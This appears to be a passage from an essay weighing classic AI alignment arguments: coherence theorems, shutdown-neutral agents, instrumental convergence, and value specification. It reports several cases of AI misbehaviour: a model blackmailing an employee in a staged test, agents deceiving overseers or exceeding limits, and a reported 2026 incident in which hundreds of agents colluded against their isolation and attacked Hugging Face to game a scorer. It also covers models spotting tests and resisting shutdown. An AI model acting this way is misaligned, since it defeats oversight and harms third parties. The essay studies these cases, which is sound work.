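Whether the agent accepts both trades or refuses both, it has an even chance of something like A and an even chance of something like B. But if it commits to accepting both, it gets the better version each time, so it should commit in advance even though neither trade appeals to it on its own. If one kind of offer is rarer, the agent can still gain by accepting the more common kind only some of the time. If the offers all go in one direction, it gains nothing.

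This is a stronger challenge than the original money pump, because the agent has to trade across the gaps in its preferences to avoid a loss. It doesn't show that the agent must adopt complete preferences. Thornley had already argued that an agent can use a plan to break ties without changing what it prefers. But an agent's behaviour matters more for safety than its preferences do, and an agent that commits to many such plans may act a lot like one with complete preferences.

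One reader of Thornley's post proposed a compromise. An agent with gaps in its preferences might behave as if it picked one utility function at random from a set and followed it for the whole series of choices. It would strictly prefer one option to another only if every function in the set agreed. Thornley thought this sounded right and close to a theorem that economists had already proved. So an agent without complete preferences has no single ranking of everything, but its behaviour isn't arbitrary, because it still respects many of the constraints of expected utility.

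Wentworth and Lorell later published their own theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. It concerns an agent that moves between states and cares only about where it ends up. Suppose the agent can reach any state from any other but always stays where it is. Staying in a given state is optimal only if no other state is better. Always staying is therefore optimal only if the agent values every state equally.

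The theorem partly answers Shah's objection, because once we assume that an agent cares about final states, not every behaviour maximises something interesting. But it doesn't answer Thornley's, because an agent with preferential gaps between all the states could also stay put without giving up anything it preferred.

Grace's argument for a pressure towards coherence needs a similar qualification. One of her examples was a creature that doesn't mind whether or not it buys a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. She expected it to settle on a price of about twelve. With Thornley's rule, it could keep the whole range and still avoid the usual money pump. It would be under some pressure to settle on a price if it often faced offers like those in the table, but nobody knows how often a real AI would face them.

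### How long the question stayed closed

How long the argument went unchallenged depends on which part of it we date. Shah publicly challenged the step from coherence to goals eleven years after Omohundro's 2007 paper. Thornley directly attacked the premise about theorems after about sixteen years, although Wentworth had cast doubt on completeness in 2019. Outside the field, completeness had been an open subject for much longer. The economist Robert Aumann wrote about preferences without it in 1962.

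Researchers closed the question too early, since anyone who read the theorems could have found the gap at any time. The conclusion may still be roughly right for other reasons. When a critic suggested that people who tried to build the most powerful agent possible would probably end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser, Thornley said this could well be right. He mainly wanted to reject the idea that, because of the mathematics, a capable agent that started out differently would have to become one.

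Since then the debate has shifted from theorems to training. In 2026 a defender of the older view wrote that developers grade AI systems on results, so training would remove any system that ran in circles, even if it "preferred" to. Another participant accepted this but pointed out that it is a claim about how people train AI, which the coherence argument needs as a separate premise. This framing seems right, because researchers can test a claim about training.

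The assumption of completeness still goes unnoticed. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which studies the values of language models, defines coherent preferences as complete and transitive because such preferences lack internal contradiction. But someone who can't rank an egg against an album hasn't contradicted themselves. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes the opposite position. It models shutdown as part of a game in which an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences and receives a shutdown instruction along with information about those preferences.

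### AI that accepts shutdown

The main practical result of reopening the question is a new approach to the old problem of designing an agent that lets its programmers correct it or switch it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong tried to describe such an agent but did not find a satisfactory design. Thornley thinks they failed because they considered only agents with complete preferences, which they believed the coherence arguments required.

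Completeness causes trouble here because when an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one settles the choice, as an extra dollar does between two equal pots. A useful agent must prefer doing its job well to doing it badly. If it is indifferent between shutdown and doing the job badly, it prefers doing the job well to shutdown, and has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If it is instead indifferent between shutdown and doing the job well, it prefers shutdown to doing the job badly, and may try to get itself switched off. The agent can be neutral in both cases only if it has a preferential gap, which complete preferences rule out.

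Thornley therefore proposed training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good hour of work to a bad hour, but has no preference between running for an hour and running for a day. It should then be unwilling to give up anything to change when it is shut down.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could make the game last longer by stepping on a button. The researchers used a reward that discouraged the agents from favouring one length of game, and scored the agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality measured how evenly an agent chose among the possible lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a nine-to-one split and 0 for an agent that always chooses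 the same length. Usefulness was the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length of the game. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on this definition of usefulness and still achieve much less than an ordinary agent. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets 100 coins. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5, yet both score perfectly on usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

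Thorstad also doubts that this drawback is necessary, because an agent that cares at all about what people want would treat an urgent request to shut down as a sign that carrying on might be disastrous, and would probably comply. Thornley's reasons for wanting gaps are strongest if developers can't count on an AI to respond this way. He argues that they can't assume an AI wants what people really want, because making it want that is the hard part of alignment.

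Wentworth and Lorell's argument raises another difficulty. If an agent expects to be offered small rewards, some for delaying shutdown and others for hastening it, it might do better by committing to take both kinds. It would then be interfering with the button, even though its preferences would still have gaps. Small grids with a few coins can't show whether a far more capable agent would find such plans. Researchers who test real systems have at least noticed the proposal. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning records of what AI agents have done into shutdown tests, cites three of Thornley's papers.

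## Have the claims about goals and power-seeking held up?

Besides the coherence argument, alignment's founders made two claims about the goals of an advanced AI. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might want only paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means. Bostrom's list includes survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Together, the claims suggest that an AI could endanger people without hating them, because they may get in the way of its goals.

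By 2022 Yudkowsky no longer felt he had to argue for either claim. In the preface to "AGI Ruin", his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he assumes that readers know what the two claims are "and why they're true". He writes that readers who can't see why "need a different introduction than this one". He mentions people who tell him to stop arguing for the claims because his side has already won, and concedes that none of the main funders in effective altruism seem "visibly in denial" about either one.

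Yudkowsky writes as if the question were closed. He states the answer without arguing for it and tells doubters to read more. An advanced text has to assume some things, and both claims had been defended at length elsewhere. But each claim has a weak version that is hard to deny and a strong version that needs much more support, and he doesn't say in the preface which version readers should already accept.

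| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | A very intelligent system could have almost any final goal. | A very intelligent system will probably have goals that people would not want. |
| Instrumental convergence | Power and resources would help an agent achieve most goals. | Capable AI systems will probably seek enough power to endanger humanity. |

### From possible to likely

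The weak version of orthogonality holds that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. This counters the common reassurance that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is right and then do it. But it doesn't show which goals a real system is likely to have. Yudkowsky once described a map of all possible minds on which humanity occupies a tiny circle. The size of the rest of the map would matter if developers picked minds from it at random, but they try to build particular kinds of mind. Builders usually succeed in making a house in the same way, even though most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses.

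In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that a system trained for a particular task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any one of the countless other things it could want. He then sets the point aside and assumes random goals to see what would follow. The AI researcher Nora Belrose rejects that assumption. She and a co-author dispute arguments that AI systems will probably scheme because more possible goals lead to scheming than don't. Such arguments treat the possible goals as equally likely, which Belrose thinks is unjustified.

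*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) sets out a version of the argument for worrying about AI that requires only that developers cannot be extremely confident about a system's goals before they release it. This is much easier to defend than the claim that bad goals are likely.

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom moves from a weak claim to a strong one. He writes that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, "implying that" many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow objects that the second claim does not follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even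 if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Thorstad also points out that showing AI systems will seek some power is not enough to support the argument for catastrophe. Most people want a salary, but very few want to rule the world. The argument must also show that AI systems will seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control.

Some people reply that gaining power would have little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is whatever an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the AI's desires, which, according to the orthogonality thesis, we can't know. His answer is only partly convincing, because delay and the risk of failure are downsides for almost any goal, and greater ability reduces both.

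In conversation, it is easy to slide from saying that AI might seek power to saying that it probably will. In the forum discussion *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, one participant sees a "very strong theoretical basis" for expecting AI to seek power, because more resources help agents achieve their goals, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks there is no risk. The usefulness of resources may be enough to establish a risk, but it doesn't show that AI is likely to seek power.

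Some defenders of the power-seeking argument state its steps separately. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070: (1) powerful AI agents become feasible to build; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned agents seek power over people; (5) this grows until humanity has lost control; and (6) the loss is a catastrophe. A reader can accept that power is useful and still give several of these premises a low probability.

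### What the theorems prove

Alex Turner, one of the researchers who worried about "hero worship" in the field, led the best-known attempt to turn instrumental convergence into mathematics. His co-authors included Rohin Shah, who had criticised the coherence argument. Their paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, was posted online in 2019 and published at a conference in 2021. It describes an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives a reward, and always follows the best possible plan. The agent's power in a state is roughly how well it could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have.

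As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and then settle in state A or state B, and cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, A and B. In four of them, the highest reward is in A or B, so the agent should stay on. If it had nine states to settle in instead of two, staying on would be best in nine cases out of ten.

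The general theorem says that if the futures open to the agent after one choice include a relabelled copy of those open after a second, then the first choice is optimal at least as often as the second when we shuffle the rewards among the states. Shutdown leaves only one future, so for most assignments of rewards the agent does better by avoiding it.

The theorem has important limits. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post about the same work, explains that the probability of avoiding shutdown depends on prior beliefs about the agent's goals, knowledge of its surroundings and the assumption that it acts optimally. The model leaves out training, so it can't show which goals a real system will acquire. The paper also gives an example in which the move that gains more power is less likely to be the best one. That move leads to a state with a power of 3/4, while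 the alternative leads to a state with a power of 2/3.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour and extended the result to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing the agent's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states a condition for applying this theory to real AI. It predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward only to the extent that they optimise the reward used in training.

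One of Thorstad's three objections to the 2021 paper is that a result about avoiding shutdown doesn't show that an AI would try to disempower people. Turner and his colleagues suggest that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they call this a conjecture.

In another objection, Thorstad imagines developers replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a sealed network of 100 harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep in slightly different ways. In the simplified example, the agent would now have 102 places to end up, and the best one would be in Dreamland for 100 out of every 102 shuffles. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, then counting states is a poor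 guide to what agents do. The objection is strong because it shows that the answer depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

Thorstad's remaining objection is to the shuffling of rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could commit many other crimes against her, and most ways of shuffling his values would make one of those crimes his favourite option. That doesn't make him likely to commit any of them, because his values came from his upbringing, not from a shuffle. An AI's goals will likewise depend on how it learns.

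Gallow accepts the assumption of random goals but still finds little support for Bostrom's list. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and asks whether she is more likely to take some actions than others. He proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each. For example, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her.

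Gallow finds that Sia will lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, intelligence, technology or resources, although a preference for having more choices may lead to some of these in particular cases. He concludes that these three tendencies give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

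Even the tendency to preserve goals is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without trying to keep its present goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether existing accounts can support his conclusion that AI is dangerous.

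Tarsney defends part of the original claim. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, though he doubts that coherence arguments show it must. He also assumes that its goals are random, meaning no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite. In his model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or gambles between them.

Suppose one option lets the agent choose between outcomes X and Y, and another lets it choose between X, Y and Z. There is a one in three chance that Z is its favourite, in which case it takes the larger menu. Otherwise both menus contain its favourite and it tosses a coin. The probability that it takes the larger menu is therefore

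1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Tarsney proves in general that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the larger of two menus if it includes every option on the smaller one. If the larger menu improves the agent's prospects whatever it wants, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will choose that menu with probability 1 and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival counts as power in this sense if a living agent could, by doing nothing, achieve whatever its death would have achieved.

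Real choices are rarely like this, because nearly every option closes off some possibilities and opens others. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options, so in many situations the theory predicts nothing. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. That situation worried the founders most, and researchers can't safely observe it.

It was therefore reasonable for researchers to treat it as settled that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals and that power is useful for many purposes. But they were premature in extending this to the claim that a trained system will have bad goals or sacrifice people to achieve them, because the theorems don't show that. Whether it happens depends on how training works, which has to be studied through experiments.

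### Blackmail tests and signing apes

In 2025 Anthropic published tests under the name "agentic misalignment". In the best-known one, an AI model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It had a goal that one employee might block, and it found an email revealing that this employee was having an affair. It sometimes blackmailed the employee. This looks like a small example of instrumental convergence, since nobody had told the model to threaten anyone.

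In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued that such tests showed less than people thought. They worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Transformer had quoted their comparison with ape-language experiments. In one of those experiments, which began in the 1960s, the chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and thrilled researchers and journalists by signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumbled request for an orange. Funders withdrew from the field after Terrace published his results.

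Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in the work on scheming. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often had no control condition and lacked a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also attributed beliefs and intentions to models in ways the results didn't justify. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA and deceived the worker. People who retold the story often left out that a researcher had suggested using the hiring site and had operated the browser.

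A menacing story can also make an ordinary result look alarming. If researchers tell a model to pursue its goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, it may waver between the two. A model told to recommend one dessert, but given information that another is better, might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. The blackmail test ruled out other ways of achieving the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

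A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers, including the blackmail study, welcomed the critique and accepted much of it. He agreed that anyone who wants to know how likely a model is to misbehave needs good controls. But he said the blackmail test was instead meant to look for any failure at all. A single violation, however contrived the situation, refutes the claim that a model always follows its developers' rules. He also objected to the suggestion that his team had admitted only in an appendix that the scenario was artificial, since they had stressed this throughout.

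He was much less sympathetic to the complaint about language. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, whose behavior on stage reveals little about the person. He replied that users mostly deal with the model's usual character, so that character's apparent beliefs and aims matter for safety. Another commenter pointed out that deception is hard to define without mentioning what the deceiver believes.

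The two sides mostly disagree about how to describe the blackmail test. Both accept that it shows what a model can do under pressure, but not how often a model would do it. The test is also weak evidence that AI systems seek power on their own, because its designers left the model so few alternatives to blackmail.

### The July 2026 incident

By mid-2026, researchers had evidence from ordinary use as well as staged scenarios. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers an investigation of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. The evidence was incomplete because companies could redact information or drop out without telling the public,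 as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains.

In July, OpenAI ran many AI agents on a test of hacking skills. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and that they worked together on ways to pass anyway. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

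Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that some agents also wanted shared computing infrastructure or login credentials. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group, which doesn't fit a simple picture of agents each pursuing its own goal.

The incident supports instrumental convergence more directly than the blackmail test does, because nobody had written a story that led the agents towards this behaviour. Very capable systems sought access, information and allies for the sake of a test score. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the report wrote that people had predicted such behaviour long ago, at least in outline. The incident also weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He had asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and took its refusal as a sign that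 language models understand which means are unacceptable. But the July agents often joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their task.

However, the agents had a specific goal, which was to do well on OpenAI's test, so the incident doesn't test theorems that average over every possible goal. It may be better evidence of what training rewards and what happens when agents face impossible tasks. The agents also behaved differently from one another. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, while another took part but vetoed a plan to manipulate people.

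Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, was more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she admits that she had expected to find agents stealing answers. She judges that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She fears that later agents with larger aims could cooperate just as well and hide it better. Her worry is reasonable, but researchers have no agreed scale for measuring how close an incident is to a takeover, and METR's finding about motive counts against reading the attack as an attempt to gain lasting power.

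Some of the criticisms in *Lessons from a Chimp* apply here too. METR's account draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so it is far more than an anecdote. But there was no control condition, and the finding about motive depends on agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect their actual motives. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI models to read most of the material, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. In at least one case, the AI doing the analysis described an agent's deceptive behaviour too favourably.

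Before the report came out, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asked whether the AI would have resisted being turned off if shutdown had threatened its score. Researchers could try to test this by putting the same model in varied situations, with suitable controls. METR could not do so because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved, even from its own researchers.

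## Did language models overturn the assumptions about values and the single attempt?

Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are claims about any advanced AI, however people build it. Alignment's founders also made three assumptions about how events would unfold: that getting human values into a machine would be a central obstacle, that takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI) would be fast, and that people would have to align the first dangerous system on their first attempt. These assumptions support one another, because a small mistake in a machine's values matters much more if the machine can escape all control within weeks.

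Language models have made all three assumptions look less certain. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, they usually do what people mean, and companies release them in a long series of versions, each somewhat better than the last.

### Getting values into a machine

The best-known statement of the problem is Yudkowsky's 2007 story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Someone in a wheelchair wants to get their mother out of a burning building and owns an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever outcome they specify. It doesn't take instructions in English, so they ask it to increase the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If they rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

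A year later, Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* attacked the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal to teach simple machines to recognise happiness in faces and voices, and then make human happiness the goal of more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky answered that the training photographs would not settle what counts as a smile. A machine could label every photograph correctly, still count microscopic smiley faces as smiles, and cover the galaxy with them. His essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) added that leaving out a single value could ruin the future. A mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever.

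Others in the field pictured the same sort of machine. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a MIRI paper, set aside systems that learn from rewards and considered an AI with a utility function, which would be hard to specify. Rohin Shah has said that when he joined the field in 2017, he thought the task was to construct a utility function, and that in hindsight this was clearly wrong.

### Barnett's challenge

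Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. His argument depends on keeping three achievements apart:

- Understanding. An AI can work out what people value.
- Specification. People have something they can consult, such as a program, that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
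- Motivation. The AI actually tries to bring about the outcomes that people value.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to lack understanding. But he thought MIRI's researchers had expected both specification and motivation to be hard, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving specification. People could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer. It also followed instructions as people intended them, unlike the Outcome Pump, which took them literally, with disastrous results.

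Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was shaping what it wanted. He argued that the complexity of wishes matters because developers must get all of it into the machine's preferences, and that the machine's ability to predict it makes no difference. Barnett objected that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting.

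Another participant restated the dispute in a form that Barnett accepted. If human values are complex, developers are unlikely to hit on them by chance when they give an AI its goals. But once a good language model exists, a very short instruction can point to those values: ask the model what is good. A defender of MIRI's position answered that "dial a random phone number and ask" is a short instruction too, and that nobody thinks it helps with alignment. Critics replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas developers could build a language model directly into the system that makes the decisions. That difference is important in practice, but the comparison still shows a gap in Barnett's case, because a system that has access to good advice may not follow it.

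### What the old texts support

Yudkowsky is right that the founders did not expect a superintelligence to be too stupid to understand people. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett himself quotes, warns that building a system that can figure out the intended goals is not enough, and that its developers must also make it pursue those goals.

Barnett is right that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI treated specification as a serious problem in itself. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that only a novice thinks the difficulty is coercing an AI that would otherwise follow its own desires, and that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication" ("Friendly AI" was his name for aligned AI). That is hard to reconcile with the view that motivation was always the main difficulty. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".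 In a talk the next year, he used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

Part of the confusion comes from the founders' picture of AI, in which programmers would write down a goal and the machine would maximise it. Specifying the goal and motivating the machine were almost the same step. With language models they are separate, because a model can describe good behaviour in detail but may not behave that way. So the founders overestimated how hard it would be to specify the goal, but they could be right about motivation.

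In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* complaining that people were misrepresenting it and that its example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". The note is partly fair, because the Outcome Pump has no mind and the story can't be about what a mind fails to understand. But the story is plainly a warning about giving goals to powerful machines. A later reviewer of Barnett's post found Yudkowsky's denial implausible and suspected it reflected a general tendency of middle-aged people to forget they have ever changed their minds. The reviewer preferred to write that "we" had once thought nobody could safely extract human values in a usable form before superintelligence, and had since learned otherwise. This is a healthier way to treat an old claim, because a community can't learn from its forecasts if it reinterprets them afterward so that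 nothing could have contradicted them.

### Does understanding make caring more likely?

One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to become so good at language before it matched humans in science. Yudkowsky thought the central role of language models was slightly good news for alignment. But he thought the success of deep learning, the method behind them, was much worse news, because nobody can see how such systems reach their answers.

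Other researchers are more optimistic. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, replies that evolution could not make our ancestors want genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas AI systems encounter human values throughout their training. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, makes a similar point more cautiously. An AI can know what honesty is without caring about it, but training is more likely to build its motives around honesty if it learns the concept early.

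In the discussion of Barnett's post, Vojta Kovarik said he thought current models did care about people's preferences, and that the main question was whether they would keep doing so in new situations and under much more pressure. Researchers can partly test this. Kovarik said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, without extra filters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, which is progress on Kovarik's test but not enough to pass it.

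### How fast would takeoff be?

Hanson and Yudkowsky began their 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which claims that its tools improve one another so effectively that it will soon be able to "suddenly burst out" and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of happening. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on "the same order of Cool" as the invention of animal or human brains. He thought an AI that could redesign itself would qualify, and that it might leave humans far behind in weeks or hours. Hanson expected improvements to come from many places and spread through the economy, so that no single project would get so far ahead.

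Neither man had much basis for calculation. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, quotes a 2010 survey in which Anders Sandberg found "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Many people in the field nevertheless reasoned as if a fast takeoff were the normal case.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano made the gradual view testable. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. His main reason was that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already useful enough to change a great deal. Even this "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, roughly the recent world average, doubling takes about 23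 years. Shah says that Christiano's essay and a piece by AI Impacts from the same month largely persuaded him that takeoff would be slow.

Events since then have mostly fitted Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's, and no AI has become a world power within days. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes progress as more incremental than some people feared, with several leading models at any time and new versions arriving steadily.

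But that evidence covers only the approach to takeoff, because takeoff itself starts at roughly human-level AI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If he is right, the period that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about has just begun. Steady improvement in models can also have sudden effects, as mathematicians found in 2026. The world economy has not yet doubled within four years or within one, so Christiano's test is still undecided.

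### Only one attempt

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that people would probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it. Yudkowsky had already explained why practice on weaker systems might not help. In *Magical Categories* he wrote that an AI with the goal of producing smiles "would appear to work correctly during its childhood", when it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had better technology, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

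So far developers have had many attempts. They release a model, discover its faults and try to correct them in the next one. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that safeguards can evolve along with the models. Researchers also practise on "model organisms", AI systems they have deliberately given a fault in order to study it and test remedies.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, argues that this makes the whole problem much easier than people expected, because developers can fail many times and learn from it. He doesn't think any new model will give its owner a decisive advantage, because new models cost too much, improve too slowly during training, and have so far improved too smoothly.

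Repeated attempts help only if developers notice their failures and survive them. Suppose a company develops ten models in turn, each with a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw. If testers catch 95 per cent of such flaws, the chance that at least one gets through is about 5 per cent. If they catch only half, the chance is about 40 per cent. Testing may also become less reliable as models improve. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models and remarkably good at recognising tests, so it might behave well just to pass them.

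The assumption of a single attempt therefore survives in a narrower form. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, expects that developers will eventually have to "one-shot" alignment, meaning trust a training method without being able to reliably check the resulting AI. The founders expected a single attempt because they thought AI would improve too suddenly to allow a second. Hubinger's reason would apply even if AI improved gradually, because at some point its work would become too complex for people to judge.

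### Is the optimistic view closing too early?

Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. The following month David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Transformer, which reported both changes, points out that even at 5 per cent, AI may be the biggest threat humanity faces.

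Hubinger gives the most detailed case for continued worry in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for his colleagues. He thinks today's models are fairly well aligned. He says it would be a close call whether he would rather rely on the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, or those of a typical person. But he thinks developers have met only the easy versions of the main problems. In early 2024 he listed three ways training might produce a dangerous AI and estimated the probability that each would be catastrophic. He returned to the list almost two years later.

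| How training might go wrong | Chance of catastrophe, as he put it in 2024 | What had happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces an AI with its own bad goals. | 5–10% | This looked increasingly unlikely, and he lowered the figure to 1–5%. |
| Later training brings out a harmful character that the model has learned to imitate. | 10–15% | It happened, but only in forms that were easy to detect. |
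| Long training on tasks such as running a business produces an AI that seeks power and hides its aims. | 20–25% | Developers had done too little of this training to find out. |

Hubinger's argument could become impossible to refute if he dismissed every success as an easy case. He mostly avoids this because he wrote down his probabilities in advance and lowered one when the evidence went against it. Carlsmith has complained about people who treat each alignment failure as bad news but learn nothing when a model behaves well.

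Leike shares Hubinger's view of the evidence. He told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because "our models aren't really superhuman yet". He said this before GPT-6 Astra and most of the year's mathematical results, and the claim already looks dated, at least in mathematics. Computers could check OpenAI's proof about 3-SAT, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether an AI's business plan or security advice is honest. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, has found that simple methods of supervising AI with the help of AI work better than he expected, but he still expects many things to break once models far exceed human ability.

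*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, tries to estimate how much alignment work remains. Its author has become less worried over the past five years, mainly because of language models, but guesses that the field has done only 10 to 20 per cent of the work and will not finish in time. The post puts the effort so far at about 10,000 person-years, compared with 15,000 to 30,000 for making steam engines safe and more than three million for rocketry up to the Apollo Moon landings. Most of these estimates came from chatbots, so the figures are useful only for showing how widely the possible answers vary.

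### The model OpenAI did not release

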